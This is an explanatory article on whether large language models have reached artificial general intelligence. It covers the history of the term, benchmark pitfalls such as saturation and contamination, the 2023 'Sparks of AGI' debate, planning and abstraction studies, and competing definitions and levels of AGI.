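# Have large language models achieved artificial general intelligence? How to judge the claim, from the Turing Test to current benchmarks

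## What is being asked, and what a judge has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with broad, human-level cognitive ability. For years people used the term for something decades away, but since 2023 a growing number have applied it to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to journalists with the words "welcome to the AGI era", as the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Many other researchers reject both statements.

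*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the two sides of the dispute over GPT-4 largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. That seems right for 2023. Since then, people have also disagreed about what the test scores mean, which needs separate treatment.

### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. A training program feeds the network a passage with the continuation hidden, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every next word-fragment, or "token"). The program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would have had a higher probability. It repeats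 this over trillions of words. To write something, the software picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

This is a method for building autocomplete, but predicting text well is harder than it sounds. A passage that ends "seven nights at $84 a night, so the bill came to" has one good continuation, and a network that reliably predicts "$588" must be doing something equivalent to multiplication. Good prediction takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

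After this first stage, a network mostly just continues text. If it is given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers train it again on instructions paired with good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as maths exercises or programs that have to pass a test. The network makes many attempts at these problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. According to Heise's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that improvements come increasingly from this later training.

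The same report describes the spread of "reasoning" models. These models generate and compare several possible outcomes before giving a final answer, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. In practice, the model writes out pages of working before it replies, trying one approach, dropping it, and trying another.

An agent is an LLM running in a loop. The model writes a request, called a "tool call", to do something such as search the web or run a program. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The harness also keeps the model's notes. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access to GPT-6, had it build a web page where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria around 250 BC, read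 the scrolls and switch between rival historical accounts of the library's ruin. This takes programming, historical research, design and storytelling, and Mollick says the model can work on a single task for days. Huxiu gives a fair warning that nearly all such demonstrations come from people with early access or ties to OpenAI.

### What the word "general" rules out

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers faster than any person. Both are superhuman at what they do, but the term AGI was meant to exclude such systems, which its proponents call "narrow".

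A system's performance and its generality are therefore separate measurements. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers put them on a grid, with levels of performance as rows and generality as columns. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints a version that lists the calculator under "Narrow Non-AI". Deep Blue is in the "Virtuoso" row, for systems that perform at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but it is still in the narrow column.

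Narrow programs cannot carry a skill from one task to another. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go but cannot use that mastery in similar games. Its successor AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go, but the paper still classes it as narrow because it learned to do so by playing itself more than five million times, not by generalizing. Goertzel (2023) writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that when a task changes a little, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works again.

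LLMs fit this scheme awkwardly. Their basic training consists of one task, which would make them as specialized as a chess engine. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this task is different because a system that masters language can then take on an open-ended set of requests. In his view, the first LLMs were already general, though barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to spread the term AGI, drew the opposite conclusion. He called LLMs "closed-scope", meaning that they cover only a subset of the tasks that people have already written about on the internet, though one so large that it looks unlimited to any single user. The two men disagree about what happens when a model is given a task outside that subset, which researchers can at least test. Goertzel was writing about the models of mid-2023, so his conclusion needs to be checked again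 for each new generation.

Generality is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes work by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system masters. Humans are not fully general either, since there are many things they do very badly. "General" therefore has to mean "general enough", and the usual standard for that is a human being.

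### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which hardly anyone in AI noticed. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilize relations between armed states. He used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could replace people in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious.

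The second coinage came from a search for a book title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on AI with broad, human-level abilities "in 2002 or so". Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Legg and his co-authors date this to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Other contributors to the book, including Pei Wang and Peter Voss, took part in the discussion. The group learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only some years later.

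They could have used "strong AI", as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did, but Goertzel disliked the term. He thought its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for a system like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Both origins of the term "AGI" therefore leave out consciousness, although debates about AGI sometimes turn to it.

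The new name also reflected one side of a dispute within the field. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that it appealed to researchers who thought their colleagues had focused too much on single tasks such as games and forgotten the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone else in the field.

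Nobody fixed a definition of AGI. In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg explains that he had a field of study in mind, and a field doesn't need a threshold for what counts as AGI. A threshold became necessary when people began to ask when AGI would arrive and the term came to mean a kind of machine. Legg now says that perhaps he should have supplied one.

The early descriptions also differ. Gubrud's is about human work that a machine can take over. The description in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, includes some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. A machine could therefore fit Gubrud's description very well while fitting the book's badly.

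### Benchmarks, and two ways they fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has about 2,500 questions across the humanities and natural sciences, and a model's score is the share of them it answers correctly.

To judge whether a model has reached human level, a tester needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The ARC Prize organization puts models into small abstract games without telling them the rules or the goal. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person in the baseline group on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison also depends on who the people are, since a chess program that beats every passer-by may lose to every grandmaster. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent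 of a high-school education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, if every pocket calculator scores 100 on a test of a hundred multiplications, the test can't show which calculator is better. When several LLMs all score in the high nineties, the remaining gaps may reflect luck or errors in the answer key as much as ability. Models can saturate a benchmark without having mastered the ability it was meant to measure.

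The other failure is contamination, which occurs when the test questions, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. If a reasoning test includes a riddle and the training data includes a web page with its solution, the model may give the right answer without working anything out. Mitchell makes this complaint about giving models the SAT or the bar exam, where a good score may reflect flexible ability or just repetition of memorized text. The standard remedy is to keep the questions private.

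A sturdier remedy is to use problems that nobody has solved, because no training set contains their answers, but someone still has to check that they are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems. The mathematician who maintains the list of problems replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature, and OpenAI's post was taken down. This was a search rather than contamination, but in both cases a retrieved answer is mistaken for a new solution. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one of them open since 1999, and this time it published 249 pages of manuscript along with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

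### The decisions, in order

Judging whether a model is an AGI requires settling five questions in order, because each answer limits the choices that come after it.

1. **Which definition?** Most definitions have at their core a machine that matches humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (2025) takes that apart in three questions: which humans, what kind of task, and how wide a range? Some definitions hardly mention cognition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in its collection a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Legg says that when people give him very different dates for AGI, he often finds that they mean different things by it.

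2. **Which human standard?** Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people typically can. His "full AGI" covers everything human minds have managed, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. A model could clear the lower bar years before the higher one.

3. **Which system?** The candidate may be the model alone or the model with its search engine, notes and other software. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since that is what people use and since outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit the cost. It is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator, and a test of memory for historical events turns into a test of web search once the system can go online. The choice can swamp everything else: Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of questions varied by as much as 37 percentage points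 with the interface that connected it to the test.

4. **Which tests?** They have to match the definition. An exam full of facts is little use to someone who defines intelligence by learning. Legg would start with a large collection of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a model that failed any one of them would fail altogether. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two hunting for some ordinary cognitive task that it could not do. Part of the equipment for this is missing. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

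5. **What do the scores show?** A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, and Mitchell's point is that the same inference may fail for a machine. Testers call this construct validity: whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Scores are also noisy, since one model can give very different results on repeated runs of the same task, and a headline figure can depend on how much failure the tester tolerates. By Huxiu's account, GPT-6 Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is good enough. At 80% the figure is 70 minutes.

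## The 2023 claim that GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck published a 155-page paper about it called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft was the first major technology company to make such a bold claim in a paper, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times story reprinted in Khaleej Times. Other researchers objected to nearly all of the team's choices of definition, model version and tests.

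### What the team claimed

The claim was milder than the paper's title. The team wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system (quoted in AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?*). The team based this on tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, where it judged the model's performance to be close to a human's.

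The word "incomplete" matters because GPT-4 did not meet the paper's definition of AGI. Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) gives that definition as systems with broad capabilities of intelligence, including reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience, at or above human level. Bubeck more or less acknowledged the shortfall in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the same month, when he agreed with his host that GPT-4 was only "lowercase" AGI. It could discuss any topic, reason about it and use tools, but it had no memory between sessions, and nobody could easily teach it anything lasting. A user who explained a new programming interface one day would have to explain it again the next. Bubeck thought it would qualify as full AGI if it had memory and could learn. He did not require a system to handle every environment or act optimally, since people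 do neither.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter. AIwire quotes him calling GPT-4 "definitely not an AGI".

The team had six months to study an unrestricted version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI tuned it to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Microsoft said that the version released to the public was less powerful.

### Why the team made up its own tasks

By 2023 AI researchers had spent decades measuring progress with benchmarks, and Bubeck thought GPT-4 had made most of them useless. Some were too easy, and others had probably leaked into the training data. Google's BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, contains a hidden code that a model should not be able to reproduce unless it was trained on the files, and GPT-4 could reproduce it.

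Exams written for people have a different problem because they take many of the candidate's abilities for granted. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and it outscored every human user of the practice website on the Amazon one. But Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, for example, because practically every human candidate will.

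Open-ended work was also hard to score. If a test asks for a film review and the model writes one quite unlike the reference answer, comparing the two doesn't show which is better. Synced's *Microsoft Does a Deep Dive on GPT-4, Finds “Sparks of AGI”* describes the method the team used instead as closer to traditional psychology than to machine learning: the researchers thought up unusual tasks and probed the responses for consistency and correctness.

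One task was to make a stable stack of a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows with space between them, then putting the laptop on top, screen down and keyboard up, as a flat platform for the rest. Axios calls the plan plausible, and it is hard to say much more because the puzzle has no answer key. The plan does suggest that a program trained on text had learned something about eggs and flat surfaces.

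Bubeck was most impressed when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use to produce diagrams with code. The result was crude, but it had a head, a horn, legs and a tail in the right arrangement. The team then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that it drew a unicorn again. GPT-4 put the horn back, which required identifying the head from a list of shapes and coordinates.

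The team also gave GPT-4 access to a calendar and email and asked it to arrange a dinner with three people, which it did. This was an early example of the argument that a language model becomes more general once it can operate other software.

### The limits the team reported

Planning was the worst of GPT-4's weaknesses. Bubeck's favourite demonstration starts from the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks which single digit to change to reach a different total, such as 378. Changing 27 to 17 works, but to find that out a solver has to try a digit, work out the result and go back if it is wrong. GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random. Worse, once it had written a wrong answer, that answer became part of the text it was continuing, and it went on to justify the mistake. Both failures happened because GPT-4 produced text one word at a time with no chance to revise.

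GPT-4 also made basic addition errors and invented facts. When the team asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was, it answered gate C2, but the correct answer was B3.

GPT-4 also could not discover anything new. Bubeck said that proving a theorem humans could not prove would unambiguously demonstrate progress, and he wondered what people would think of a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could follow. He called such discoveries plausible but was not sure they would come. OpenAI's internal model made some in August 2026, when it solved ten open problems.

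### The objections

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they had no access to the early version. They could put the same questions to the public GPT-4, but Microsoft had said this version was weaker, so any failure could be attributed to that. The team's main point, however, was about breadth, and anyone with a subscription could see a good deal of breadth in the public model, although this did not confirm the individual feats.

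The secrecy of the training data was a more serious problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's design or training text. Without that information, nobody could tell whether the model had worked out an answer or reproduced one from its training data. His colleague Ernest Davis added that OpenAI had begun to put users' experiments into the training data, so even a new puzzle might be a valid test only the first time someone used it.

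Bubeck had also wondered whether GPT-4's answers to his first mathematical puzzles and requests for poetry analysis were somewhere on the internet. He therefore asked it to draw a unicorn, an unlikely use of a language meant for mathematics. He was "pretty sure" that no such drawing existed online, and said that further experiments had confirmed it. The repaired horn is better evidence than the drawing, because an edit to a particular damaged program is harder to copy. Still, only a search of the training data could have settled whether GPT-4 was copying.

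The selection of examples was another concern, because the team devised the tasks and judged the answers itself. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University noted that the team had called its approach subjective and informal in the paper's introduction, and Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, told the New York Times that the model's behaviour was not always consistent. In the paper's defence, a single success can refute the claim that a language model could never do a given task, and many experts would have made that claim in 2022. The team also published failures as well as successes. But a claim about human-level performance requires knowing how often the model would succeed on similar tasks, which a single success can't show.

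Microsoft also had a financial interest in the claim, having invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Sap said that big companies were turning the research paper into a PR pitch, and Marcus called this one a press release. Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because it would capture other researchers' imagination. These motives are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't make it false. Altman had at least as much to gain from announcing AGI, and he declined to do so. Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois, quoted in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), said that the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims". Her criticism seems fair when applied to the title, but a little harsh when applied to the text.

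Marcus's best point was that calling a system an early yet incomplete AGI rules out almost nothing. He asked whether a calculator could also count as one. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which could do thousands of things a calculator can't. But he was right about the phrase, because it is hard to think of a test result that would have shown GPT-4 not to be an early and incomplete version of something nobody had yet built.

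### Planning, tested properly

Two groups soon ran the kind of controlled test that the Microsoft team had not, using versions of GPT-4 available to outsiders. Their results are now dated, and newer models have reversed one group's findings.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI research. Coloured blocks sit on a table or on each other, a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and the solver has to list the moves that produce a given stack. One program generated 600 problems with three to five blocks each, and another checked every plan, so grading didn't depend on human judgment. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the problems. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 (78%) succeeded. Averaged over all the types of problem in the study, GPT-4's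 success rate was about 12%.

Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the problems by changing the words but not the underlying rules. For example, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". This change does not affect conventional planning software. But GPT-4, working without an example, produced only one correct plan out of 600, down from 210 with the original wording. When random strings replaced the names, it solved none. The group concluded that the earlier successes came from familiar words and not from reasoning about the rules. However, they tested people only on the plain version, and people might struggle with the disguised version too.

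*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) repeated the exercise with 360 new, much harder problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools. The table shows how many problems each system solved, with the best conventional planner for comparison.

| System | Plain names | Disguised names |
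|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when they were disguised, whereas the disguise had wiped out GPT-4's score. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized the original domain in four of the domains, identifying Blocksworld, for example, from its structure alone. Past exposure may have helped it there. In the other four, which it never recognized, it solved 134 problems in disguise and 141 in plain words, so recognition cannot be the main explanation. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to training for problems that require reasoning. That would fit Bubeck's diagnosis, since a reasoning model can try a step and abandon it. The conventional planner still needs far less computation,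 often finishing in seconds on a single processor.

### Abstraction, where the picture is less tidy

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested a different ability, inferring a rule from a few examples. They used ConceptARC, a collection of 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4 had scored 25% at best in an earlier study, but that study used a very bare prompt and gave GPT-4 the grids as text, while people saw pictures.

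Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, addressed both complaints by writing fuller instructions, adding a solved example and allowing three guesses, as people had. GPT-4's score rose to 33%, against 91% for people. On the 48 easiest puzzles, which the earlier study had used to check that its participants were paying attention, GPT-4 scored 69% and people 95%. A version of GPT-4 that was given the puzzles as pictures did worse, solving 25% of the easy ones.

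Two years later the gap in the headline score had gone. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a study from the same institute, gave the 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3 as text. It got 77% right on the first try, and people got 73%. (The 91% for people allowed three tries.)

The group also asked each model to state the rule it had used, and these statements were less impressive. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. About 27% of o3's correct answers were based on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% for people.

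That comparison is weaker than it looks. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, and if all of those were also unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%. People also never saw the colour codes, so the codes could not mislead them. The results on the picture version are harder to dismiss. On that version, o3 scored 6%, or 29% when it could write programs to analyse the image.

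These models date from 2025 and have since fallen well behind the best. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles in the same style, with ten test grids each instead of the usual few, so that a rule that works only by luck is likely to fail on at least one. The best model averaged 63%, but no model got all ten grids right on even 24% of the puzzles. That is poor consistency, but if errors fell at random, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles, so the best model must have found a reliable rule for a fair number of them. The study didn't test the strongest systems of 2026, because it covered only models with downloadable weights.

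### "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here"

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist and former director of research at Google, claimed without hedging that AGI had arrived. Their essay in Noema magazine, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the leading models of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but what mattered was that people could program it for all sorts of jobs. Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* quotes Norvig as saying that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", like powered flight at Kitty Hawk in 1903.

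The essay lists five ways in which the models were general: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they handle (images and sound as well as text), the languages they speak, and their ability to follow instructions. The argument relies mostly on the last. A user can invent a task, such as finding "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, like "give" and "take". The model can attempt it without retraining, which a narrow system could not do.

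A model could pick up a new task from a prompt, but it did not retain the task after the session ended. Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not learn because of this lack of retention. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were looking at much the same behaviour, but they gave models credit for picking up the task.

The essay offers four explanations for why so few people agreed that AGI had arrived: healthy scepticism about tests, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep humans special, and worry about the economic consequences. The two men accepted that a model that passes the bar exam is not a lawyer, because its training may have been narrowly tuned to that kind of question. But they disagreed with critics who held that a neural network could not be intelligent without built-in logical symbols. They argued that if a system passes a well-designed test, it doesn't matter how the system was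 built, and that anyone who disagrees should propose a better test.

Critics soon replied to the essay. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode, called it a maze of hype and moving goalposts. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, written with Davis, also accused the two men of moving the goalposts and resented how they had explained their critics' motives. Marcus and Davis reported that Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, agreed that the essay had lowered the bar.

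Marcus and Davis based much of their case on a list of failures. The essay had said that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and others can score. Marcus and Davis replied that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at the multiplication. As evidence of weak planning, they cited Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the Blocksworld study. The essay's claim was probably too strong in 2023. But a list of failures goes out of date as models improve, and the criticism about planning no longer applies to the best models.

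Marcus and Davis's other argument, which does not depend on any score, is that being useful for many purposes does not make something a general intelligence. Engineers designed the World Wide Web for sharing scientific papers, and it turned out to be good for shopping and much else, but nobody calls it a general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that a language model performs the tasks itself, whereas the web does not. The two sides would still disagree about reliability. Marcus and Davis consider it part of what AGI means, so a system that often fails at simple things is not AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider it something engineers improve afterwards, as they did with computers after ENIAC.

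## Choosing a definition of AGI and a human standard

Because of that disagreement about reliability, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could call a model an AGI when Marcus and Davis would not, even if all four agreed about what it did. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine definitions before proposing its own. Definitions differ in what they measure and in which humans they use for comparison, and the choice of humans can matter more.

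### A formula for intelligence

The most exact definition comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reduced a long list of definitions, mostly by psychologists, to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

They start from a game played in rounds. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any test or puzzle fits this form. In their example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins, another guess may win more often, and a good player notices this after a while.

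The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- **π** (pi) is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
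- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2 to the power −K(μ)** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth.
- **Σ** (sigma) means that these weighted rewards are added up over every environment in E, and **Υ** (upsilon) is the total.

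The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits them but continues with 58. An intelligent agent tries the simple rule first, and it does well on average because simple environments have the most weight.

Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because chess contributes only one term, with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue gets almost nothing from the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learning program, which only keeps a table of the actions that were rewarded after each observation, would score higher.

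Nobody can calculate Υ, because nobody can calculate K. A tester who finds a short program for an environment can't always prove that it is the shortest, because that would require running every shorter program and checking that none of them does the same job. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem.

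A practical test could use a finite sample of environments, but someone would have to choose the sample. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the programs. Legg and Hutter expect this to make little difference for reasonable languages, though a ten-bit difference in program length changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

A bigger problem for judging claims about AGI is that the formula has no pass mark. It ranks agents, with a perfect but incomputable agent called AIXI at the top, but it doesn't specify the human level. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score well, since much of the brain is specialized for processing input from the human senses.

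### Paid work

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, offers a definition that businesses find easier to use, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that under this definition a system has to cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely by itself. The definition does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking.

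Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that an AI would meet the definition only if employers would rather hire it than a human for almost any job. Todd thought AI clearly did not meet this standard when Claude Opus 4.6 was current.

Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what a system can do and its use of economic value as a yardstick. But they point out that some abilities have no obvious price. Emotional intelligence may help a chief executive succeed, for example, but a company's accounts measure it only indirectly. They also worry about making AGI depend on deployment. If a machine could do a doctor's work but the law forbade it, they would count the ability, while a definition based on work actually done would not.

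In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus objects to redefining AGI in economic terms instead of cognitive ones. He has a point about the later and better-known uses of the term, but Gubrud's 1997 description was already largely about replacing human labour.

The charter's wording is ambiguous. "Most" work could mean most occupations or the work that accounts for most wages, and "outperform humans" could mean beating the typical worker or the best one. Paraphrases have also changed the definition. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which leaves out manual work and requires AI only to match humans.

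### A ladder with percentiles

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with levels in a grid of performance and generality. They borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, where an agreed scale lets people say how much a car can do without arguing over whether it is "really" autonomous. A system's level depends on how well it performs across most tasks of the relevant kind. From level 2 upwards, it is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

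| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General systems placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
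| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

("Exceptional" is the newer name for the level originally called "Virtuoso".)

To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports this rating. It says the framework placed current systems in "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI, but the framework's table lists ChatGPT in the general column.

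The ladder is most useful for placing rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. They put Legg's, which is based on what people can typically do, at Competent. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore just mean different levels of it. The charter's placement is debatable, though, because if "outperform humans" means beating the typical worker, Competent would fit better.

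Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark and did not say which tasks belong on the list. Nor did they specify what share of the tasks counts as "most", though they guessed that it would be a very high percentage but not 100. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, published a framework meant to supply the missing measurements, but they concede that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with people. Judges can therefore use the ladder to decide what to look for, but not yet to produce a rating that everyone has to accept.

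### Clear cases instead of a threshold

In February 2026, the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that a threshold isn't necessary. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but that people recognize clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however fast it is.

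On this view, a system needs enough breadth and enough depth. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing strongly in them rather than merely producing something that sounds right. The four academics then consider three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second includes doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They conclude that current models meet the first two tiers and that this is enough for AGI.

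Many useful concepts work like this. Nobody knows exactly how many grains make a heap, but a truckload of sand is one and three grains are not. The method is less helpful for things unlike any of the clear cases, such as an LLM, which resembles neither a person nor a calculator. An LLM may beat most people at one task and fail at another that a child can do, and we can't tell from the clear cases how much the failures should count.

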